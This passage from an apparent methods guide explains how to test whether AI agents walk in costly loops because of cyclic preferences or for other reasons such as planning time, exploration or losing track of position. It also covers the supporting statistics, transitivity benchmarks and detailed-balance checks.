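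The original agent had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with a "do nothing" action. Its penalty was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did it. The total number of steps in cycles, including idle steps, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the agents had replaced much of their walking with standing still.

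Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points. On levels that it solved only with the extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

A rough calculation shows why training might reward circling. Solving a level in 30 steps earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. Running out of time after 120 steps with three boxes in place earns 3 − 12 = −9. A four-step loop reduces the reward by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than 0.4/20, or 2 percentage points. The discount used in training penalizes delay further and raises this threshold.

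Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined another Sokoban agent with the same design, though they did not study loops. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The plan they decoded improved steadily without the agent moving. They also tested versions of the agent saved every million steps during early training. The more accurately probes could read a version's plan, the more additional levels it tended to solve when given five steps to think.

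An agent has to carry information from step to step to benefit in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no recurrent memory, which computed its plan afresh at every step. Its plan did not improve over time, so if such a network walks in circles, it isn't doing so to gain thinking time.

Some of the Sokoban agent's loops had other causes. In a level with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered its activations to fix one route at the start, it followed that route without the detour. In another level, it kept putting one box on a target, removing it and putting a second box there instead. Once it had made a level unsolvable, it circled until time ran out. By then it had little left to gain, and every available action carried the same 0.1 penalty, so the circling wasn't costly in the sense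 a tester needs, which requires that the agent had an option with a smaller penalty.

### Offering a cheaper substitute

The Sokoban experiments suggest a general method. The tester works out what the agent might be getting from the cycle, offers it separately for less than the agent gives up by cycling, and sees whether the cycling stops. The tester can provide the substitute in advance, swap it in just as the agent is about to start a cycle, or let the agent choose it. Letting the agent choose requires retraining, which takes the most work, but it shows whether agents choose the substitute and whether they use it more as the amount they must give up for it falls.

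The substitute should provide the suspected benefit and as little else as possible. Six thinking steps give the Sokoban agent time to plan, but they also mean that its network has already run for six steps when it first moves. An agent that had merely learned to circle during its first few steps on any level might stop circling because those steps had already passed. To check, the tester could show the agent a blank board for six steps before the level appears, which runs the network for just as long but gives the agent nothing to plan. If the cycles continue after the blank board but mostly disappear after six thinking steps on the real level, planning is the better explanation.

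The size of the penalty for waiting also matters. At 0.1 per step, it is no smaller than the penalty for walking, so an agent that needs only thinking time has no reason to prefer waiting. At 0.05 per step, the total penalty for waiting four steps is 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Waiting is already free in the triangle, so an agent that pays for a lap there probably isn't doing it to gain thinking time, unless it thinks more when it moves than when it waits. A language model might, because it may write several paragraphs about a new position and only a few words after a round in which nothing happened. To control for this, the tester can ask for reasoning of the same length in every round, or let the model reason for as long as it likes before each choice. The agent that enjoys clockwise moves should keep paying in either case.

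### When one lap is worth its fee

Suppose A has two slot machines. One pays $1 on every play and the other pays nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It gets ten plays but sees its winnings only at the end, so it can't find the better machine by playing. A screen at C names the better machine and is right 90 percent of the time. The tester offers only clockwise moves at $1 each, so the agent has to pay $3 for a full lap to read the screen and return to the machines.

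The *value of information* is how much the information raises the expected winnings from the agent's best choice. Without the screen, the agent can only guess, so its expected winnings are $10 × 0.5 = $5. After one lap, it follows the screen, and its expected winnings are $10 × 0.9 = $9. The information is worth $4 and the lap costs $3, so the lap leaves the agent $1 better off on average.

Now suppose the screen gives a new, independent reading on each visit. If the second reading agrees with the first, the agent stays with the machine it had already picked. If the readings disagree, the two machines are equally likely to be the better one, so switching is no improvement. The second reading never leads to a better choice, and the agent still picks the right machine with probability

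0.9² + 0.5 × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.9.

With a third reading, the agent could follow the majority and be right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. But the two extra laps would cost $6 and raise its expected winnings by only 72 cents.

| Laps | Chance of picking the better machine | Expected winnings | Fees | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 90% | $9.00 | $3 | $6.00 |
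| 2 | 90% | $9.00 | $6 | $3.00 |
| 3 | 97.2% | $9.72 | $9 | $0.72 |

The agent pays for one lap and then stops, although it is back at the same position with the same offer. The lap-count argument attributes this pattern to something other than position. The calculation depends on what the agent expects to learn, so it would also pay for the first lap if it wrongly believed there was a screen at C.

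### Removing the reason to explore

The simplest control is to familiarize the agent with the loop before charging for it. The tester can let the agent go round for free until it has seen everything in the loop, or give it a full written description. A description is safer for language models, because free laps appear in the transcript and the model may continue the pattern.

Many reinforcement-learning agents take random actions during training to discover what works. The tester should switch these off and freeze the weights, so that the agent can't be cycling to gather data for later training. The agent may still explore within a single run. The Sokoban agent had finished training when Taufeeque and colleagues recorded its cycles. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how language models trained on slot-machine problems acquire a general policy for exploring unfamiliar ones. Such a model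 can learn from the results in its context with its weights frozen.

The tester should freeze the agent's weights but not wipe its memory between laps. An agent that forgets what the screen showed has the same reason to go round again, so it may keep repeating the costly cycle.

A third control is to make sure the agent can't learn anything on the loop. The tester could put the screen at A in the example. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, showed their agent the whole grid at every step, partly because this removes the need to explore, remember earlier observations or form beliefs about hidden parts of the world.

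The tester can also leave the agent too little time to use what it learns. With n plays left, reading the screen is worth 0.4n dollars. That is $4 with ten plays left and $2.80 with seven, which is less than the fee. If the session ends as soon as the agent gets back to A, the information is worth nothing. An agent that enjoys clockwise moves would pay for the lap however many plays were left.

Psychologists use this control to separate exploration from preference in people. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes the Horizon Task, in which a person plays short games with two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, which in some games are one play of one machine and three of the other. The person then gets either one free choice or six.

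With only one choice left, trying the less familiar machine can't improve a later decision. If people still favour or avoid it, they may like or dislike uncertainty itself. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore measures deliberate exploration by how much more often people pick the less familiar machine with six choices left than with one.

Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in part of the frontal cortex. People then picked the less familiar machine less often at the start of six-choice games, with no detectable change in one-choice games. This suggests that the extra information seeking is partly separate from people's general attitude to uncertainty.

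In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 people who had done the task. People sought more information and chose less predictably when they had six choices ahead than when they had one. Neural networks given each player's identity correctly predicted about 82 percent of first choices in one-choice games and 76 percent in six-choice games. The difference was already present in people's first game, so it didn't come only from experience with the task.

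People became more predictable as a six-choice game went on, but even their last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game. The end of a long session is therefore a poor substitute for a short one. Zajkowski and colleagues give another reason to focus on the first free choice. After it, people tend to play the machine they think is better and so learn more about it, which makes the effects of reward and information hard to separate. A costly-cycle test should compare choices at the first offer in short and long sessions, with the same information available before each.

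### Do language models explore enough to explain a lap?

A tester shouldn't assume that a language model goes round a loop to explore, because many models explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), model agents chose which of two peers should do a task in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs that peer was the worse one.

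Reasoning before answering can change this. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that thinking made models seek more information, and brought them to human levels when the payouts stayed fixed. When the payouts changed over time, the models still explored less effectively than people. The best guide is how the model under test behaves. If it doesn't seek more information in long sessions than in short ones, exploration is an unlikely reason for its laps.

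The fee itself may make a model explore. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that language models explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. They suggest that models have learned from their training text to expect rewards on a certain scale. A model that sees a series of losses may therefore try other moves simply because the rewards are negative.

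To check, the tester can present the same costs as gains the agent gives up. In the triangle, instead of paying $1 per move, the agent starts with $4 rather than $10 and earns $1 for each round in which it stays put. If it moves k times in six rounds, it ends with

4 + (6 − k) = 10 − k dollars,

the same as before. If the model completes laps only in the version with fees, the wording of the cost is part of the explanation. Austin and colleagues also found that the names of the actions affect exploration, so the tester should swap the labels between runs.

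### Agents that have lost track of where they are

An agent may also go round a cycle because it doesn't realise it has visited those states before. Arghal and colleagues asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on grids of various sizes. They stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out cases where the model was stuck moving back and forth. If the shortest path is 20 steps, for example, the model can take up to 30, and five trips to the next square and back use up the ten spare steps.

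The cap makes sense for measuring how well a model heads for a goal. But in a costly-cycle test, the back-and-forth movement is the behaviour to explain, so the tester should record it and find out what stops it.

About 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode the model's internal map of each grid. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map. But the probe identified only about 70 percent of squares correctly, and errors in the decoded map will make some bad moves look right by chance.

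Models did worse when fog hid distant squares of the grid until the agent came near them. In this version, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards dead ends it had already found, even though it had a record of its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking also did both. Its written reasoning was mostly about its current position, with little about what it had done earlier.

A full record did not always keep models from returning to the same cells in Einarsson's *MazeEval* (2025) either. Eight models received their coordinates, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, the goal's location and a list of every position they had visited. The test ended if a model visited the same cell ten times, and every failure happened this way. OpenAI's o3 solved all the standard mazes, which went up to 15 × 15 cells, and one of 30 × 30.

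Most of the other models failed on smaller mazes when the instructions were in Icelandic than when they were in English. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved mazes of up to 12 × 12 in English but only 8 × 8 in Icelandic. There is no obvious reason why a preference for walking in loops would depend on the language, so this suggests that the models had difficulty finding the way.

For a lost agent, the substitute is help with navigation. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) had a simple program walk the corridors of a maze and consult the model only at junctions. The program told the model that it was at a junction and brought it back from dead ends. GPT-4o's success rate rose by up to 92 percentage points on mazes of intermediate size, but the improvement largely disappeared at 30 × 30. These mazes had no loops, and the program did more than track position, so the result doesn't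 show how many laps tracking alone would prevent.

In the triangle, the tester can begin each offer with a line such as "You are at A. You have moved from A to B, from B to C and from C to A." An agent that was lost should now stop, while one with cyclic preferences should continue. The line shouldn't give the total fees, because seeing the total, as Lichtenstein's student did, could make an agent with cyclic preferences stop too.

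### Matching each explanation to a control

Some of these controls affect more than one cause. For example, extra time to reason may also help a lost agent work out where it is. The tester should therefore try each control separately on fresh copies of the agent and compare their laps with those of copies that get no help.

| Why the agent goes round | What should remove the laps | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
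| To learn something | Show it everything beforehand, or end the session when the lap ends | Don't wipe its memory between laps |
| To gain thinking time | Provide free waiting steps or more room to reason | Compare with an equal delay that gives it nothing to plan |
| It changes its plan on the way | Fix one route at the start | Use routes that are equally good |
| It takes random actions left over from training | Switch them off and freeze the weights | It may still explore within a run |
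| The fee prompts it to explore | Present the fee as a gain it gives up | Keep the final sums equal |
| It has lost track of its position | State its position and past moves, or let a program do the tracking | Don't add up its losses |
| It has no cheaper option | Let it stay where it is for free | Make sure that staying doesn't end the session |
| It has cyclic preferences or enjoys the moves | None of the above; only a fee higher than it is willing to pay | Check that it notices the fee |

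## Noise, sample size and checks that the test works

Agents that sometimes choose at random can complete laps by accident. Suppose an agent wants none of the three trades in a cycle but accepts each with probability 0.2. It completes a lap in 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of attempts. If the tester runs 100 copies, the chance that at least one completes a lap is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

The figure of 0.8 percent applies only if the run ends at the first refusal. If the tester repeats each refused offer once, to allow for slips, a bad trade goes through with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and 4.7 percent of runs contain a lap. If the tester always makes 15 offers and repeats each trade until the agent takes it, 60 percent of runs contain a lap, because the agent needs to accept only three of the 15 offers. The tester should work out the accidental rate for the stopping rule in use. The swap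 for an identical item gives a rough estimate of how often the agent accepts a bad trade.

Laps in several runs are much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than a lap in one run. If each run has a 0.8 percent chance of containing an accidental lap, the chance that two or more runs in ten contain one is only about 0.3 percent. An agent that has cyclic preferences and accepts 90 percent of offers completes a lap in most runs.

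Random choices produce false route effects too. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, whatever its past, and the tester runs it ten times after each of two routes. In 26 percent of experiments, the number of times it picks A will differ between the two routes by three or more.

### Different choices after an identical history

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, measured how much language models' choices vary when their history is the same. They used AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, can order tests and then gives a diagnosis. They removed the diagnosis from each finished consultation and had the same model write a new one ten times. Each model had 20 cases with ten consultations per case, so it produced 2,000 new diagnoses.

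| Model | Consultations where all ten diagnoses were right or all ten wrong | Consultations where between 20 and 80 percent were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

If a tester ran GPT-5-mini once after each of two routes and got two different diagnoses, the difference could be due to chance. The models sometimes got these cases right and sometimes wrong, so they may vary less on typical cases. But the table can also understate the variation, because ten wrong diagnoses may all be different, and a model with a 95 percent chance of being right each time still gets all ten right in 60 percent of consultations.

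Resampling from one transcript is cheap, but it shows only what the model does after that transcript. Suppose a tester writes ten transcripts for each route and resamples each of them ten times. If the choice depends entirely on details of the transcript, the 100 choices carry no more information than ten. More generally, if the tester takes m choices from each transcript, and choices from the same transcript have correlation ρ, they are worth

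(total number of choices)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent choices. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 100 choices are worth about 18.

With some models, testers can avoid sampling noise. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labelled two options 1 and 2 and read the probability that each model would begin its answer with each label. This gives the choice probability from one query, but it works only with models whose output probabilities are available, and it measures the choice before any reasoning.

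Making a model always give its most likely answer is a poor substitute for sampling its answers many times, because it can hide a difference between routes. A model that chooses A in 62 percent of samples after one route and 52 percent after another would choose A every time after both.

### Comparing choices after two routes

Suppose an agent chooses A in 62 of 100 runs after one route and in 48 of 100 after another. If the route made no difference, the best estimate of its rate would be 110/200 = 0.55, and the standard error of the gap would be

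√(0.55 × 0.45 × 2/100) = 0.070.

The gap of 0.14 is 1.99 standard errors. If the route had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be 0.047 (the p-value). The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.003 to 0.277.

A tester can also shuffle the 200 route labels at random many times and count how often the gap reaches 14 points. That happens in about 6.5 percent of shuffles. The two methods give results on opposite sides of the usual 5 percent threshold, so the gap justifies repeating the experiment but doesn't establish that the routes differ. Even if the agent's true rates were 62 and 48 percent, a new experiment with 100 runs per route would reach the threshold only about half the time.

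To choose the sample size in advance, the tester picks the smallest difference worth detecting. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed on each route is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

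| Rates to tell apart | Runs per route, 80% power | Runs per route, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 2,091 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 515 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 121 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 48 |

These numbers refer to independent runs, and the tester should fix them beforehand. If there is no real effect, someone who checks the results after each 20 percent of the planned runs, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will still find one about 14 percent of the time.

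A result below the threshold doesn't show that the route has no effect. If an agent chooses A in half of 385 runs after each route, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so any effect is probably smaller than 7 points.

### Many states and many comparisons

A tester who compares routes in several states needs a measure that combines them. One choice is the *conditional mutual information* between action and route given the state, which measures how much knowing the route helps to predict the action for someone who already knows the state. In bits, it is

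I(a; r | s) = Σ p(s, r, a) log₂[p(a | s, r)/p(a | s)],

where the sum covers every state s, route r and action a. It is zero exactly when the route makes no difference to the action probabilities in any state. For rates of 62 and 48 percent in one state, it is 0.014 bits. For an agent that moves to A 90 percent of the time after one route and 10 percent after the other, it is 0.53 bits. With two equally common routes, the maximum is 1 bit.

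Conditioning on the state can reveal effects of the route that cancel out when states are pooled. Suppose that in one state an agent chooses A 70 percent of the time after the first route and 30 percent after the second, and in another state the rates are reversed. If the two states are equally common, the agent chooses A half the time after each route overall, but the conditional mutual information between route and choice, given the state, is 0.12 bits. If the tester has measured the agent's beliefs, the tester can condition on both the beliefs and the state.

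Estimates from limited data are too high, because chance differences between routes always add to them. With N choices, a memoryless agent will show about

(number of states) × (actions − 1) × (routes − 1)/(2N ln 2)

bits on average. For 50 states, three actions, four routes and 2,000 choices, that is 0.11 bits, nearly as much as in the cancelling example. The tester can correct for this by shuffling the route labels within each state, recomputing the measure many times, and checking whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

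The measure doesn't show which states are responsible, and testing each state separately raises the chance of finding a false effect. With 20 states and a 5 percent threshold, a memoryless agent will show at least one false effect 64 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, and keeps the chance of any false effect below 5 percent. At this stricter threshold, telling 50 from 60 percent takes 732 runs per route instead of 385.

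Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported effects that are false, is less strict than Bonferroni. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05k/20, where k is its place in the list, and reports the effects for that p-value and all smaller ones. If the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.03, their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If none of the larger p-values meets its limit, the tester reports three effects, compared with one under Bonferroni. Gill and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate when deciding in which medical cases a model relied on being able to order tests. For GPT-5-mini, 26 of 150 cases passed.

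### When intransitive answers are evidence of cyclic preferences

If an agent answers at random, its choices among three items form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. An agent with a firm ranking that slips on one answer in ten produces a cycle in 9 percent of groups of three:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Five items make ten such groups, so one cycle among them is about what this agent would produce by slips alone.

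Slips are most common when the agent has only a weak preference between the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that compares pairs of statements in a political science task. Swapping the order of the two statements changed the winner in 37 percent of the pairs about which JEV was least certain, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where it gave its choice a probability above 95 percent. When JEV compared every pair of 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 groups of three (0.8 percent) formed cycles. Random answers would have produced about 20,500 cycles.

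A habit of picking whichever option comes first also creates cycles. If the tester shuffles the positions and asks about each pair once, an agent that always picks the first option effectively chooses at random. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Several of the models showed large position biases. More capable models produced fewer cycles, which would be hard to explain if the cycles came mainly from stable cyclic preferences.

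Models can also give intransitive answers to factual questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of US city populations. The model's answers fitted a mixture of rankings. The most common ranking put Denver, which is actually 19th, in 41st place, and some others put it third. Denver appeared in unusually many violations of strong stochastic transitivity. A tester can use factual questions of similar difficulty as a baseline for how many cycles confusion alone produces.

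Even a cycle in an agent's majority choices may come from a mixture of rankings, as it did in the model whose training left it divided between three rankings. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if an agent draws a ranking at random for each answer, the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2. The divided model's probabilities were 0.67, 0.68 and 0.65, which add up to exactly 2. An agent that makes each choice 90 percent of the time has a sum of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

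This criterion is stricter than counting cycles. With 20 answers per pair and a rate of 80 percent for each choice, the three rates sum to 2.4 with a standard error of about 0.15, which is convincing evidence that the true sum exceeds 2.

The divided model would pay for a full lap in 30 percent of attempts (0.67 × 0.68 × 0.65) if it drew a new ranking for every trade, but it would never do so if it kept one ranking for the whole conversation.

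### The transitivity benchmark

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* tested language models against two probabilistic forms of transitivity. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, if an agent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. The *mixture model* requires that the answers could have come from some mixture of rankings. Neither implies the other. For example, an agent that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but not the mixture model.

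The options came from five sets of five gambles that psychologists had used with people. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that they can produce a cycle, just as the academic contracts with similar salaries can.

The ten Llama models compared every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, making 60,000 trials. The researchers restricted each answer to a single token, so the models couldn't reason before answering. No trial could influence another.

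The researchers then calculated a *Bayes factor* for each combination of model, gamble set, format and form of transitivity. This is the ratio of the probability of the answers under the transitive model to their probability under a model that allows cycles. They counted a value below 0.316 as a violation. Of 600 Bayes factors, 11 were violations, ten for the mixture model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced seven of the 11. Six occurred when the question gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. This formatting shouldn't affect a preference about money.

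The low number of violations is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems, because the researchers pooled the two presentation orders. A model that always chose the first gamble would have picked each option in a pair exactly half the time, and choice probabilities of one half for every pair satisfy both forms of transitivity. A test of transitivity therefore also needs a check that the agent responds to the options, such as whether it chooses a gamble with both better odds and a larger prize than the alternative.

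Wasson and colleagues, from the same research group, later tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick on moral choices. The models judged which of two acts was worse, such as throwing rocks at cows or copying an exam answer. Each model judged 12 sets of 21 comparisons, and each set covered seven moral principles. Sampling noise can't explain the violations, because the researchers read the probabilities directly.

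Of the 60 sets, 36 met weak stochastic transitivity and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Only eight showed one ranking with at least 90 percent certainty on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, most of the violations disappeared, and four of the five models met both forms of transitivity. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

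Averaging across contexts can also create a cycle. Suppose an agent's probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one context and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The agent ranks the options A, B, C in the first context and B, C, A in the second. But the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which put A over B, B over C and C over A. A tester should analyse each wording and presentation order separately before pooling them.

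### Comparing a loop in both directions

An agent that sometimes chooses at random will now and then complete a lap in either direction, so the tester needs a version of the cycle test that uses probabilities. Let P(A→B) be the probability that an agent holding A moves to B when it has the chance. *Kolmogorov's criterion* requires that, round every loop, the probabilities multiply to the same number in both directions. For the triangle,

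P(A→B) × P(B→C) × P(C→A) = P(A→C) × P(C→B) × P(B→A).

If this holds for every loop, and the agent can reverse every move it can make, a potential function V exists such that

ln[P(A→B)/P(B→A)] = V(B) − V(A),

and likewise for every other pair. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the log ratios add up to zero round every loop, as a state-based agent's prices do.

When trades are free, *logistic* choice, a common model of noisy decisions, meets the criterion exactly. If a trade improves the agent's position by d, in units of its noise, the agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Dividing this by the probability of accepting the reverse trade gives e^d. For a state-based agent, the gains around a loop sum to zero, so the ratios multiply to 1.

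With a fee, the criterion generally fails even for a state-based agent. Suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2, and acceptance is logistic:

| Fee | Clockwise product (A–B–C–A) | Anticlockwise product (A–C–B–A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064 | 0.881 × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.500 × 0.500 × 0.047 = 0.0119 | 0.731 × 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.0104 |

At a fee of 1, the clockwise product is 14 percent larger even though the agent has a potential, so the tester should use free trades for this comparison.

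If the fee can't be removed, the tester can compare log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], instead of log probabilities. For a logistic agent with gain d and fee c, the log odds of accepting are d − c. In the example, they add up to 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 clockwise and 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 anticlockwise. Half the difference between the two sums measures the cyclic part of the agent's preferences, as with the sums of prices. This method depends on the logistic form, which the tester can check by varying the fee.

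Cyclic preferences produce a much larger difference between the two directions than noise does. If a logistic agent values each clockwise trade at 2 and each anticlockwise trade at −2, the product of its acceptance probabilities at zero fee is 0.68 clockwise and 0.0017 anticlockwise, a ratio of about 400. With 100 offers of each move, the 95 percent margin of error on this ratio for the state-based agent in the table is about a factor of two either way.

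### Chains of words and formulas

In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in language models. *Detailed balance* means that, in the long run, an agent moves from each state to any other as often as it moves back. Detailed balance is equivalent to Kolmogorov's criterion for a process that can reach every state from every other.

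In one task, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each given a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as WIZARDS, and had to produce another word with the same total. Each model made 20,000 attempts. Claude produced only five different valid words, Gemini 13 and GPT-5 Nano 645. GPT-5 Nano's attempts included 140 groups of three words in which every move had occurred in both directions. For each group, multiplying the probabilities of the moves round the loop gave roughly the same result in either direction, within sampling error.

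A second agent combined several language models to write mathematical formulas that fit a set of data. Its 50,228 recorded moves contained 620 groups of three formulas, and the products were again roughly equal. Song and colleagues also fitted a potential to each agent's moves and measured the correlation between differences in potential and the log ratios, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They compared the result with scrambled data, in which each move led to a random state, and with simulated data that obeyed detailed balance.

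| Agent | Measured correlation | Scrambled data | Simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, words adding up to 100 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Several models, formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five-letter words starting with S | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 Nano, random strings of numbers | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The agents working with words and formulas came closer to detailed balance than the one working with meaningless strings, but none came as close as the simulated data. The comparison is also most informative about moves that occur in both directions. In the word task, GPT-5 Nano made 8,805 moves whose reverse never appeared, and a strong circulation would produce such one-way moves. The researchers also checked these moves and found most of them compatible with the fitted potential, though many had occurred only once.

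A potential fitted to such moves doesn't necessarily describe what a model prefers. If a model ignores the word it receives and draws the next one from a fixed list, with common words more likely, the product of the transition probabilities round any loop is the same in both directions. The potential then depends only on how often the model writes each word. Claude came close to this, with every attempt from PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE leading to ATTITUDE. The models also didn't choose between offered options or give anything up by moving. The formula agent tended to move towards formulas with a favourable potential, but these didn't necessarily fit the data better.

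The results count against a strong tendency to cycle in one direction in these tasks. They can't show whether a model's choices depend on its route, because each attempt at the word task gave the model only the current word.

### Calibration on agents of known type

Before testing an agent whose preferences are unknown, a tester should run the whole procedure on programs whose preferences they wrote. The table of agent types gives the expected results. A memoryless program that chooses at random at a known rate shows whether the false-positive rate is right. In 1,000 complete route tests at the 5 percent level, it should produce about 50 false effects, and a count outside 36 to 64 suggests a mistake in the design or the analysis. A program that chooses A 50 percent of the time after one route and 60 percent after the other should produce a positive result in about 80 percent of tests with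 385 runs per route.

Programs with adjustable memory show how strong a dependence on the past has to be before the test detects it. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built an agent of this kind by adding an artificial mood to a language model. A simple program scores the tone of each exchange, updates the mood and describes it to the model in the next prompt. With mood a, speed of change u, tone â and inertia μ between 0 and 1, the update is

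new u = μu + (1 − μ)(â − a), new a = a + new u.

Subaharan ran a 25-turn conversation that turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, with five runs for each setting. Subaharan measured dependence on the past as *hysteresis*, the area between the mood's path on the way down and its path on the way back up. Hysteresis was 0 for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 with a stored mood but no inertia, 6.85 with inertia μ = 0.8 and 21.19 with μ = 0.95. At μ = 0.95, the mood did not recover before the conversation ended.

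Measuring hysteresis can't replace a route test, because the agent receives different messages on the way down and on the way up, whereas both conversations in a route test end with the same messages. With μ = 0, the update sets the new mood equal to the latest tone, so the stored mood keeps nothing from earlier turns, yet its hysteresis was still 4.36.

Suppose one route has two hostile messages (tone −1) and the other has two friendly ones (tone +1), and both end with the same number of neutral messages (tone 0). If the agent's replies don't affect the tone, its mood after the hostile route is:

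| Neutral messages at the end | μ = 0 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.37 |

The signs are reversed after the friendly route. With μ = 0.8, the difference is large at first, almost zero after five neutral messages, and small and in the opposite direction after six. With μ = 0.95, the mood changes so slowly that the difference is small at first and grows later. A tester who always used five neutral messages would miss most of the effect of moderate inertia, and one who used a single message would underestimate strong inertia.

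The tester can turn the mood into choices by letting it set the log odds of accepting an offer. After one neutral message, the agent with μ = 0.8 accepts 34 percent of the time on the hostile route and 66 percent on the friendly one, so 34 runs per route give 80 percent power. With μ = 0.95, the rates are 44 and 56 percent, and the same power takes 301 runs per route. If the test misses these effects more than 20 percent of the time, the tester can correct it before using it on an agent for which the right answer is unknown.

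Programs can't reveal problems that arise only when a language model reads the transcripts. To find these, the tester can give the model a known preference, for example by instructing it never to go straight back to the position it just left, and check that the route test detects that preference. As a control, the tester can also compare two batches of runs that followed the same route, where any difference beyond chance must come from the procedure.
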